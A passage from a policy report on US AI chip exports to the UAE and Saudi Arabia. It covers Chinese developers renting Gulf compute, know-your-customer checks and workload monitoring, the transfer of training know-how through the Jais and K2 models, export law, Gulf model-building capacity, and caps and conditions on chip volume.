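Two later pieces of evidence are less direct. In August 2026, BIS opened a review prompted by Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The review shows that officials took Chinese access seriously, but opening it was not a finding that Moonshot trained the model on rented foreign chips. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were rushing to secure computing capacity. That fits with the B300s that appeared on the resale market after data centers lost the chance to rent them to Chinese customers.

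None of this shows that Chinese developers have rented from G42, Humain or Stargate UAE, or rules out smaller deals through other Gulf data centers. Outsiders would have trouble finding out about such deals because cloud companies don't normally publish their customer lists, and a contract with a reseller would not name the final user.

Large rentals may well have been rare in the Gulf, because most of the planned chips have not arrived, American companies were to receive four-fifths of the Emirati allowance, and G42 has a lot to lose before April. But the new licenses for Malaysia and its neighbors now make it harder for operators there to obtain chips, while G42 can still import them freely. Chinese customers who lose their suppliers in Johor may try Abu Dhabi, under their own names or someone else's.

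### Checking who the customer is

The rule depends on operators knowing their customers. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A "know your customer" check starts with the company's name and registration. The operator then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, finds out who is paying, and asks what the customer will run and whether it will resell any of the computing time.

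A customer check works well against a Chinese company that signs under its own name. It also catches a subsidiary that hasn't taken care to hide its ownership, since many company registers list shareholders. It works much less well against a customer that has prepared for the check.

| Arrangement | What the Gulf operator sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | A new firm in Singapore or Dubai with local directors | The source of the money, or a young firm ordering far more than it could use |
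| Reseller | A known cloud company | The reseller's own records of its customers |
| Sublease | An approved customer whose use suddenly grows | Log-ins by people who don't work for that customer |
| Moved headquarters | A genuine foreign company with Chinese founders | Evidence that managers in China still run it |

In the Malaysian case, the Chinese developer used a shell company. It had first signed through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to The Wall Street Journal. When scrutiny there increased, it set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. An operator that checked only the directors would have missed the link to the developer. To find it, the operator would have had to learn who owned the holding company, and that information is not public in some offshore registers.

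An operator that rents out chips through a reseller may do everything properly and still not know who is using them. At Neom, Humain would be relying on Nebius's checks, and if one of Nebius's customers sublet its share, Nebius would be relying on that customer's checks. With that third contract in place, the operator would have little chance of identifying the user without help. Nothing public suggests that Chinese developers are among Nebius's customers at Neom.

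The operator could require resellers to name their final customers, bar them from subleasing without permission, and reserve the right to inspect their records. Resellers dislike naming their customers because the operator could then approach those customers directly. Resellers could instead give the names to an independent auditor, who could confirm to the operator that no customer has a Chinese parent company.

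A Chinese AI company that moves its headquarters abroad may fall outside the license requirement even if the operator checks its customers properly. Suppose the company's founders and main engineers move to Singapore and set up a new company there, owned by themselves and a group of investors. The operator may discover Chinese shareholders, but the requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and that may no longer be China. BIS would have to show that the move was only on paper.

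Whether an operator had "knowledge" can also be disputed. An operator can't protect itself by refusing to ask questions, and it should ask more if, for example, a company founded last month wants 5,000 chips and a stranger offers to pay. But prosecutors would still have to show what the operator knew, and an operator that collected plausible documents could say it was deceived.

### Watching what the chips are doing

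Workload monitoring can help operators check whether customers are using the chips as they claim. A large training run is hard to hide from the operator. At two kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips draw about 20 megawatts almost continuously, a tenth of the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The chips work in sync and exchange data at regular intervals. The job also periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model so that a breakdown doesn't destroy weeks of work.

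Inference, such as answering users' questions, involves many small, separate jobs, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. An operator can often distinguish it from training by checking power use, network traffic and storage records, without reading the customer's data. If a firm says it needs the chips for a hotel-booking assistant and then runs 10,000 of them in step for two months, the operator has good reason to investigate.

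The distinction between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights accordingly. Much of that work is generating answers, so its power use can resemble that of inference. A customer can also split a project across several accounts.

The recommender exemption also needs monitoring. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses AI to recommend videos and also develops language models, and the same chips can do either job. If an operator rented chips to ByteDance under the exemption, someone would have to keep checking that the company was still using them to recommend videos.

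Workload monitoring can't identify the customer, because a training run for a company in Hangzhou looks the same as one for a company in Paris. The operator needs to verify who is supposed to be using the chips and check the logs to see whether the use fits. Confidential computing makes the use harder to check if it hides the program from the operator, who can still see the number of chips, their power use and the length of the job.

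Someone who does not profit from the rental also has to review the logs, because a salesperson may prefer not to know much about a customer paying $58 million for two months. At a host-operated site, the host's own staff would normally keep the logs, so G42's promised monitoring display would help here only if it showed American officials which customers were using the chips and how many each was using.

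### Limits set by chip suppliers

Nvidia has reportedly used a simpler safeguard, a quota requiring 51% non-Chinese use. If such a quota applies to computing time, it prevents a data center from serving mainly Chinese customers but still allows substantial Chinese training. In a hall of 10,000 GB300s, Chinese customers could use 4,900, more than 24 times the new government threshold. The quota also depends on the same customer checks, because a Chinese developer's shell company in Singapore would otherwise count toward the 51%.

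Sellers have also reportedly refused to supply some operators. Refusal is more effective than a quota, since an operator can't rent out chips it never receives. But the seller has to know or suspect the operator's plans, and the operator may find another supplier. The seller would also have difficulty noticing if an operator it did supply changed how it used the chips two years after delivery.

### The case for letting Chinese companies rent

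Some people see renting as the least bad way for Chinese developers to use American chips. A company that rents has to renew its access every month, and the operator can close its account, whereas a company that buys smuggled chips can use them in private for years. During a crisis, the US government could cut off many renters at once. Officials could also learn how much computing power Chinese developers were using and when they were starting large training runs.

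Another argument for allowing these rentals is commercial. Money that Chinese developers spend on rented Nvidia chips does not go to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Developers who can't rent abroad will have more reason to make Huawei's chips work, and their experience will help Huawei improve them. Some will buy smuggled chips instead.

Renting creates the most dependence when the chips are used for inference. A Chinese company that serves foreign users from rented chips in Abu Dhabi needs those chips every day, and its service stops if the operator cuts it off. Training creates much less dependence. After a 60-day training run, the developer has the model's weights and can run it on Chinese chips, so closing the account afterwards achieves little.

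The benefit of observing Chinese developers also depends on their using their real names. A developer renting through two shell companies and a reseller can't be usefully observed. The November rule may increase the hidden share of renting, even though the total could fall, because the Chinese customers most likely to leave are those that identified themselves. Those behind shell companies can continue until someone finds them.

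BIS could reduce this problem by granting licenses that let Chinese companies rent openly for inference, on condition that the operator names the customer, caps the number of chips and reports any job that looks like training. An honest customer would then have a reason to apply instead of hiding. BIS has promised only to consider each case, and operators will not know how readily it will grant these licenses until it decides the first applications.

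## Passing on training know-how through joint projects

Training know-how passes mainly between people who work on the same model. The best-documented case in the Gulf is Jais, a family of Arabic models built by three partners: Cerebras, a US maker of unusually large AI chips; Inception, a G42 company; and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Some of the university's staff went on to build the K2 models. None of this work required a new Gulf campus, and the partners trained the first Jais model on machines in California.

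### From Jais to K2

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes that first model, which has 13 billion parameters. Of the 31 authors, 14 worked at MBZUAI, ten at Inception and seven at Cerebras. They used 16 Cerebras systems in Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42. By late 2024, G42 was Cerebras's largest customer, according to CSIS.

The team had much less Arabic text than English, so it tested how much English to add. Adding English made models of 1.3 billion parameters or fewer worse at Arabic. It helped larger models, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. A team that had tested only small models would have wrongly concluded that adding English hurts performance in Arabic at any size.

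The same partners released a 70-billion-parameter successor in December 2025. The Jais Team's technical report, *Jais 2* (2026), lists the core contributors by task but not by employer. It names six people under training and infrastructure and 33 under post-training, the later stage when a model learns to follow instructions. Two of the six, Gurpreet Gosal and Joel Hestness, were Cerebras staff in 2023. If they still were, Cerebras remained involved in training and infrastructure, the most specialized part of the work.

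MBZUAI was also building models under its own name. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the university trained from scratch on Nvidia's H200 chips. In September 2026, its Institute of Foundation Models released the six K2 Horizon models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that the release includes the institute's own software for training on large clusters.

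The Express Tribune reported a complete release in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). A day later, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing. Xing's November report lists both the data and the pipelines that produced them as released.

| Model | Largest version | Organizations named in the report | What they published |
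|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (2023) | 13 billion parameters | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Weights and a description of the methods |
| K2-Think (2025) | 32 billion | MBZUAI | Weights and code |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | MBZUAI | Weights, training data and training history |
| Jais 2 (2025) | 70 billion | MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras | Weights and much of the recipe |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | 375 billion | MBZUAI | Weights, data, code, logs and data pipelines |

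### What the university's staff can do now

In 2023, MBZUAI's researchers trained a mid-sized model with the company that made the machines. Two years later, the university could train K2-V2, a model five times as large, on another company's chips, recover from hardware faults automatically and decide for itself when a run had gone wrong. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, K2-V2's main training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of what 10,000 GB300s could do in 60 days, so the staff's experience is with runs much smaller than the new campuses would allow.

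Some of this skill probably came from working on Jais. At least five of the 14 MBZUAI researchers who co-wrote the first Jais paper also co-wrote K2-Think, and K2-V2 reused Arabic data collected for Jais. But not all of it came from Cerebras, since another Abu Dhabi laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model, before Jais came out.

Cerebras machines also spare engineers one of the hardest parts of training a large model on Nvidia chips, which is splitting it across many processors and keeping them all busy. Sahu and colleagues explain that the Cerebras system "fully bypasses" this complexity. MBZUAI's engineers therefore had to learn this skill elsewhere. For K2-V2, they used Nvidia's openly available training software and started from the settings of an earlier K2 model.

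It is also unclear how many of these people live in the UAE. Cornelißen notes that the Institute of Foundation Models works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Engineers in California may have contributed a good deal to a model that carries only MBZUAI's name.

### What know-how consists of

| Part of know-how | Does hosting a data center teach it? | Does training a model together teach it? |
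|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No, but anyone can read them | Somewhat, by showing which ones work |
| Unpublished recipes | No | Yes, if the partner shares them |
| Cluster operation | Only power, cooling and repairs, unless the host's staff also run the jobs | Yes |
| Judgment of experienced people | No | Yes, though it takes more than one project |

Running a data center building teaches little about training AI models, and the UAE already knew how to run data centers before American companies arrived. Khazna reportedly had 24 of them by late 2024. If OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE as planned, Khazna's technicians will learn to cool and repair GB300 racks without finding out what OpenAI is computing on them. G42 and Humain learn more at sites they operate themselves, because their own engineers have to keep customers' jobs running.

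A training recipe includes the exact mix of data, the order in which the model sees it and hundreds of settings. Finding a good one is expensive. The Jais 2 team ran 56 studies on small models to choose its data mix, then tested the best candidates on a larger model. It settled on 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic data. Anyone can now copy those proportions. But the team's report identifies the three English web collections it compared only as "Corpus 1", "Corpus 2" and "Corpus 3", so an outsider can't tell which one performed best, while a colleague on the project would know.

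Some settings do damage without any visible failure. During training, a program called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts each weight by roughly:

change = learning rate × average gradient ÷ (typical gradient size + ε)

The gradient gives the direction to move the weight, the learning rate sets how far, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first Jais model used an ε of 10⁻⁹. While preparing Jais 2, the team noticed that the typical gradient in some layers had become about as small as ε. When the two are equal, the denominator doubles and the weight moves only half as far as it should. Training doesn't crash, but those layers learn too slowly. The team reduced ε to 10⁻¹⁵, and someone who has seen this problem once will check for it next time.

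Judgment matters most when a long run starts to go wrong. The loss, a measure of the model's errors, sometimes jumps. Going back to the last saved copy wastes computing time, but carrying on can leave the model permanently worse. MBZUAI's engineers learned to let narrow spikes pass and restart after wide ones. Their software restarts the run only if the loss stays above one threshold for a series of steps and also exceeds a second, higher threshold. It did so around step 464,000 of 1.25 million.

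The engineers also departed from published advice on the learning rate. Shane Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras had found that it should fall to zero by the end of training, and MBZUAI's small tests supported this. In the full K2-V2 run, however, the model seemed to stop learning once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the engineers kept it at 1%. They had learned the rule from Cerebras's papers, but they needed a large run of their own to find out where it failed.

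### What US export law covers

US export regulations control goods and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. Whether the information requires a license depends on whether that item is on the control list. Designs for advanced chips are covered. The list has no entry for methods of training a language model, so even an unpublished data recipe can normally go to the UAE without a license. The regulations don't apply to published information, or to the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish.

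A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country. A similar rule applies abroad. If a Cerebras engineer in Abu Dhabi showed controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, Cerebras might need a license for China. The company normally wouldn't need one for the engineer to explain to the same colleague how to choose a learning rate.

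Know-how about operating a cluster comes closer to being controlled, because the regulations cover some technology for the "use" of advanced computers. They define use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS generally requires technology to cover all six before it counts. Advice on restarting a failed training job covers only one, so it generally wouldn't meet that definition.

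Separate rules limit what Americans may do for others, even when they transfer nothing on the control list. These rules cover support for weapons of mass destruction, for military intelligence in China and certain other countries, and for some advanced chip production in China. An American would not normally need a license to teach MBZUAI students to train an Arabic model. An American who took a job training a commercial chatbot in Shanghai would not normally need one either, unless they knew the work would serve one of the prohibited purposes.

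If the Chinese employer is on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign organizations, giving it unpublished American training code would require a license. An employee's skills are much harder to control, and methods that MBZUAI's staff develop themselves in Abu Dhabi are generally not American technology.

The US government could add training methods to the control list. Every American AI laboratory with Chinese employees might then need deemed-export licenses for its own staff, and officials would have to distinguish secret methods from ordinary professional skill. The abandoned control on closed weights would have been easier to enforce because it covered a file that an inspector could identify.

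Contracts can cover what the export rules leave out. Microsoft's agreement with G42 reportedly requires G42 to ask permission before it shares Microsoft's technology with other governments or militaries. Such a clause lets Microsoft sue G42 if it hands over code, but is of little use against a former G42 engineer who remembers how something worked.

### From the Gulf to China

Some members of Congress fear that technology and know-how that reach the UAE will then go on to China. A Chinese company could hire an engineer from G42 or MBZUAI, researchers on a joint project could share code before publication, or a former employee could advise an old colleague in Beijing. There is no publicly documented case of unpublished training know-how from a US-Emirati project reaching a Chinese developer by any of these routes.

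The public evidence concerns Emirati ties to Chinese companies. US officials have criticized ties between G42's portfolio companies and Chinese military and intelligence firms. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The Emirati telecom company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. These ties are reasons to doubt how far the UAE has separated from China, but a fund can own shares in Alibaba without sharing any training know-how with it.

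Staff movement is a more plausible route because much of the workforce comes from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than 50% in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. Most of the UAE's AI workers have already moved for study or work and may have fewer ties to Abu Dhabi, and the war with Iran gives them another reason to leave.

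The estimate comes from a single workforce report, and it doesn't show where the other 85% studied or where people go when they leave. An engineer educated in India who moves from Abu Dhabi to London takes know-how out of the UAE, but not to China. A better test would be to track the later jobs of the people named on the Jais and K2 reports, though that would still miss anyone who gave advice privately.

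The technical reports give better evidence of a flow in the opposite direction, from China to the Gulf. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government put on the Entity List in March 2025, compiled about 40% of the Arabic text collected for the first Jais model, not counting translations. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and followed a training approach introduced by DeepSeek. In both cases the material was publicly available, so neither shows a private exchange with China.

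Chinese developers probably have little to learn from the Emirati projects about training a good model. By its developers' own account, K2-V2 only approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model. Chinese developers would gain more from unpublished methods used at OpenAI or Anthropic, or from experience of running 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips together, experience that is hard to get in China because of export controls. Nothing public suggests that joint projects in the Gulf have passed on either.

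### Would the know-how spread anyway?

One reply to the critics is that open research and worldwide hiring would spread these skills even without data centers in the Gulf. This is clearly true of published methods. Cheng and colleagues built K2-Think with public datasets and mostly published techniques. They then published their own results, including a failed experiment that could save others time. Limiting the model to shorter answers early in reinforcement learning left it worse than before, even after they lifted the limit.

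K2 Horizon goes further by releasing its data pipelines, which are, in Xing's words, what "open releases most rarely disclose". A developer in Hangzhou can study them without hiring anyone from Abu Dhabi. So the largest known transfer of training know-how from the UAE to other countries, including China, is deliberate and legal.

Hiring can also pass on training know-how without a campus. MBZUAI can recruit an experienced engineer in Silicon Valley to teach colleagues in Abu Dhabi by video call, and a Chinese company can recruit in California too. In a case unrelated to the Gulf, the US Department of Justice accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms.

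The reply is weaker for training recipes that leading companies keep secret. A departing employee knows only part of a recipe and may remember it badly, while a joint training project can give a partner's whole team the code, the logs and months of daily contact with the people who wrote the code. MBZUAI's openness doesn't change this, because the university can't publish methods that OpenAI hasn't shared with it.

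Large campuses also help spread know-how indirectly, because engineers need chips to practice on. Someone hired from an American lab can explain how to run 10,000 chips, but colleagues with access to only 500 can't learn to do it. Chips that G42 and Humain control are therefore more useful for building these skills than chips in a data hall that OpenAI runs.

How much know-how Stargate UAE passes on will depend on who works there and what they do. If OpenAI only serves customers from Abu Dhabi, the use the partners' announcement emphasized, local staff could learn something about running models but little about training them. If OpenAI starts training models there alongside G42's engineers, those engineers could learn methods it has never published within a year or two. Under current rules, much of that teaching would not need an export license.

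## Gulf states building AI capability of their own

A Gulf company with enough chips and skilled engineers can build a strong AI model without smuggling, hacking or hiding anything. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. Nothing public suggests that either company has used that many to train one model, but 35,000 would be enough for a training run roughly as large as the leading American ones of early 2025. Critics count building such a model as a leak, while supporters of the deals say they are meant to produce a capable Gulf partner.

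### What 35,000 chips could train

The formula from the rental example gives the size of such a run. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 40% use and 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the result is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The same chips could repeat the main training of MBZUAI's K2-V2 in under two days. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest known models included only one from the Gulf, Metabrain, built by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Most of the estimates below come from that list, and some are rough. The figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, is more recent.

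| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| K2-V2 (MBZUAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Metabrain (Aramco) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative |
| **35,000 GB300s for 90 days** | **2.7 × 10²⁶** |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Developers don't publish training compute for the strongest models of 2026, but informal estimates are around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. G42 would need about 14 months to do that much computation with 35,000 chips, or seven months if it used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout. A 90-day run would still exceed 10²⁶ operations. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI expects only about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

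The name "GB300" is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses it for a module that combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips. If the Commerce Department meant 35,000 modules, each company could buy 70,000 AI chips, and the 90-day run would double to 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Grok 4's.

The power figures suggest it meant single chips. Just Security estimates that 35,000 would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2.9 kilowatts per chip, presumably including cooling. Humain's plan for about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts comes to 3.1 kilowatts each. If 70,000 chips shared 100 megawatts, each would get 1.4 kilowatts, which is less than the racks alone draw per chip.

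Either way, the calculation overstates what G42 and Humain could do, because it assumes that one training run gets every chip and works the first time. Developers usually spend more on experiments than on the final run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The two companies also need some of their chips to serve customers.

The combined 16-bit speed of 35,000 GB300s equals that of about 88,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. A data center with that much computing power would have been the largest for AI in the world in August 2024, but the record has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper from August 2026 on the limits of national AI programs, calls a cluster of 100,000 chips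 "the working unit of frontier compute in 2026".

### How good the models are now

MBZUAI's K2 Horizon is the strongest Emirati model family with published scores. The model directory LLMBase lists the largest version at 37.8 for intelligence, apparently on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. A score of 47 has also circulated for the same model, perhaps from a different version of the index.

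Even a score of 47 would put it behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen came out about two weeks earlier and scored 52, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52, and OpenAI already runs it inside the UAE for business customers. An Emirati company that wants good answers from a local data center can therefore get them from OpenAI.

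The university has improved quickly, though. K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) released with G42 and Cerebras in January, scores 11 on Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* page, against a median of 8 for comparable models. If both scores use the same version of the index, K2 Horizon more than tripled that result in about seven months. By MBZUAI's own assessment, its three smallest K2 Horizon models, made for phones and watches, are also the best of their size.

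No comparable independent score is publicly known for Allam, Humain's Arabic model. Aramco's Metabrain is an older model for industrial use, and its size is a weak predictor of how it would do on current tests.

### Chips, people or data?

The comparison with Qwen suggests that chips are not the main reason K2 Horizon is behind. K2 Horizon's largest version has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, and Qwen has only 27 billion in total, so training either model on the same amount of text takes a similar amount of computation. Alibaba probably trained on better data, used more of it, or did more in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Some of those methods also need a lot of computing power, so more chips would help, but MBZUAI would also need to know how to use them effectively.

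A shortage of skilled people is probably what limits the Gulf states most. Just Security finds that G42 lacks the talent and capacity of the big American cloud companies, and the war with Iran makes recruitment harder because the UAE depends on migrants. The scarcity of Arabic text matters less, since general models are trained mostly on English text and code. More valuable data, such as difficult tasks with reliable answers, requires experienced people to produce it.

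Money is a smaller problem. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 90-day run would cost about $300 million. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that the seven largest Gulf funds accounted for 43% of the money sovereign funds deployed worldwide in one year.

Chips would limit the Gulf companies if they tried to match the best models of 2027. G42 can now import as many as Nvidia will sell it, but it also needs finished buildings. Just Security's researchers modeled a data center in the UAE with a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year. Under those assumptions, it would probably earn less than one in the United States.

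### From training models to using them

Both countries have partly turned from training frontier models to applying existing ones. Saudi officials began to emphasize applications before the war, according to Just Security, and Aramco is working with IBM on industrial AI. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) recounts how Humain started with Allam and has moved on to a chatbot, computers and business software.

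The UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed in November to a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now talks about the country exporting intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). That plan needs many chips to run models, but the models could be American.

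The UAE is still developing its own models. In July, when G42 joined an alliance for secure open AI that Nvidia had started, Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). MBZUAI released K2 Horizon five weeks later. The same chips can serve customers this year and train a model next year, so the Gulf states could still train models later despite their turn toward applications.

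### Surveillance and military use

A state doesn't need a frontier model to monitor its population. Suppose a security service has a model read transcripts of ten minutes of speech a day from each of ten million people. That is about 2,000 tokens per person, or 20 billion in total. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token needs about 60 billion operations to read each token, so the daily total is 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. One GB300 running at 20% of its peak can do about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ a day. The service would need 28 chips, less than half a rack, plus some more to transcribe the recordings.

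There is no public evidence that the Emirati or Saudi government uses the new chips this way, but the UAE's record of hacking journalists and activists makes the possibility worth taking seriously. However, a government could get 28 chips under almost any export policy and run a free Chinese model on them, so refusing to build gigawatt campuses would do little to prevent this kind of surveillance.

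Military use is already official policy. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes how the UAE is bringing AI into defense and autonomous systems through EDGE, a state-owned arms group, and with the American defense company L3Harris. Washington supports some of this, since the UAE is a defense partner and has been under Iranian attack. The greater concern is that the UAE could use the chips in wars Washington doesn't support, or keep using them after the two governments fall out.

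### Influence over American companies

American AI companies need money, electricity and customers, and Abu Dhabi offers all three. OpenAI has signed agreements with its government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share of OpenAI's next financing round, which could raise $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If the Emirati government then asked OpenAI to loosen its limits on police use of its models, the request would come from OpenAI's landlord, a large customer and possibly a shareholder.

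OpenAI could do without the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE more easily than it could do without the investors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing fleet used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and had been tripling every year. If it triples again in 2026, those 200 megawatts will be less than 4% of the total.

The UAE can also influence Washington through these companies. Just Security expects the July rule to give the UAE more say over American AI policy, and a company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi has good reason to lobby against new restrictions on the country.

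### Seizing the chips

Just Security wrote in 2025 that a Gulf government might try to seize the chips if it felt Washington was breaking its promises, or if AI became too important to leave in foreign hands. No Gulf government has publicly threatened this. At a site like Stargate UAE, the government would start with advantages, because an Emirati company owns the building and Emirati police control the roads.

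The government could keep the American staff out and leave the power on. OpenAI and Oracle could still lock their accounts from abroad, delete data and refuse to release decryption keys. The host might therefore not get usable model weights, but its engineers could probably disconnect the machines, erase them and install new software. They would then have a working cluster to train or run Emirati models.

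Without replacements, the cluster would shrink slowly. If 5% of the chips failed for good each year, 35,000 would fall to about 30,000 after three years. Obsolescence would matter more, because the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, the chips sold each quarter would provide 16 times as much computing power after three years.

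The larger penalty would come from Washington. The US government could freeze some of the Emirati investment in the United States, which the Federal Register rule of July 2026 values at more than $1 trillion. It could also stop chip deliveries and reconsider its military support in the middle of a war. An open seizure would make sense for the UAE only in a crisis, most plausibly after Washington had cut off the services the country relied on.

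Steps short of seizure are easier to imagine. The Emirati government could give its ministries priority use of the machines in an emergency, or forbid companies to take hardware out of the country. It would not need to seize G42's chips, which are already under Emirati control.

### The case for a capable Gulf partner

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build up AI anyway, so it is better for them to use American technology. The Middle East Institute wrote in February 2026 that the deals "anchor the Gulf states more firmly in the US tech sphere" and bring Gulf money into American AI companies. The Commerce Department similarly justified the November 2025 licenses as a way to promote American dominance in AI.

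Such an anchor works through habit and the need for upgrades. G42's engineers write software for Nvidia's chips, its data halls are cooled for Nvidia's racks, and within a few years it will want the next generation. Switching to Huawei would mean redoing much of this work. ORF Middle East, a research group, warns countries about this kind of lock-in to foreign, export-controlled technology, though for Washington the lock-in is the benefit.

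The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that China would have supplied the chips instead. When the deals began in 2025, Just Security could identify only one planned foreign deployment of Huawei's AI chips, 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and expected Chinese production to fall short of domestic demand. Production has grown since, but Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Washington had refused, the Gulf would probably have had far fewer advanced chips for several years.

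Using American chips also doesn't stop Gulf developers from adopting Chinese model designs. Xing reports that MBZUAI copied the number and width of the layers in three of its K2 Horizon models from Alibaba's Qwen3. The two largest K2 Horizon models follow an approach that DeepSeek published. Gulf investors are also putting money into projects outside the United States. Abu Dhabi's MGX is backing a French data center for the AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. The deals therefore tie the Gulf to American hardware for now, but they restrict its choice of models and investments less.

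How long the United States and the Gulf states stay friendly matters more than any of this. A chip delivered in 2026 may still be useful in 2031, under a different American president and perhaps different Gulf policies. People who expect the partnership to last can treat Emirati capability as an addition to America's own, at least against Iran or China, but those who doubt it will want limits that still work if the two sides fall out.

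### Why safeguards against China don't help

Suppose G42 trains a model on all 35,000 chips and gives it to the Emirati security services. An inspector will find every chip in its rack, and a location check will place them in the UAE. The customer check will confirm that the customer is G42 and has no Chinese parent. Monitoring will show a large training run, which G42 is free to carry out. An egress limit is meant to stop stolen weights from leaving, but G42 owns these weights and can leave them where they are. Confidential computing might even help keep the model secret from American officials.

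These safeguards are meant to detect unauthorized users, so they don't apply to an approved buyer. The US government would have to limit what that buyer can get or do.

| Limit | What it could restrain | UAE after July 2026 | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | The size of the models the host can train | None in the rule | Each license covers a set amount |
| Share reserved for US companies | How much computing power the host controls | None in the rule | None made public |
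| End-use terms | Particular uses, such as certain weapons | General export rules, now narrower | General rules and unpublished license conditions |
| Control of software updates | Use of the chips after a dispute | No license needed for approved users | License needed for controlled software |
| Control of spare parts | The same | Approved users can import replacement chips freely | Replacement chips need a license |

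### Caps and shares

The July rule describes itself as consistent with the May 2025 cooperation framework, but it contains neither the reported cap of 500,000 chips a year nor the four-fifths share for American companies. An exporter would therefore not break the rule by shipping G42 more than the remaining fifth, or 100,000 chips, in a year. The two governments may still treat the numbers as a political understanding.

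Even the reported cap would have left G42 with a lot of computing power. With one year's share, 100,000 chips, it could do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With three years' share, it could do about 2.3 × 10²⁷, more than informal estimates of the compute used to train today's best models.

A cap on the number of chips also loosens over time, because newer chips are more powerful. Humain, for example, plans to start adding Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027, according to EconoTimes. A cap on total computing power would avoid this problem and, if fixed, would become stricter relative to the rest of the world as computing power elsewhere grows.

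Reserving a share of compute for American companies does more to limit what the host can do in normal times, since the host can't use OpenAI's machines to train its own model. But it also puts more chips within the host's reach if it decides to seize them. Humain has promised 50 of its next 84 megawatts, about 60%, to a US customer, but that is a business deal, and Humain could agree to a different share next time.

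### End-use terms

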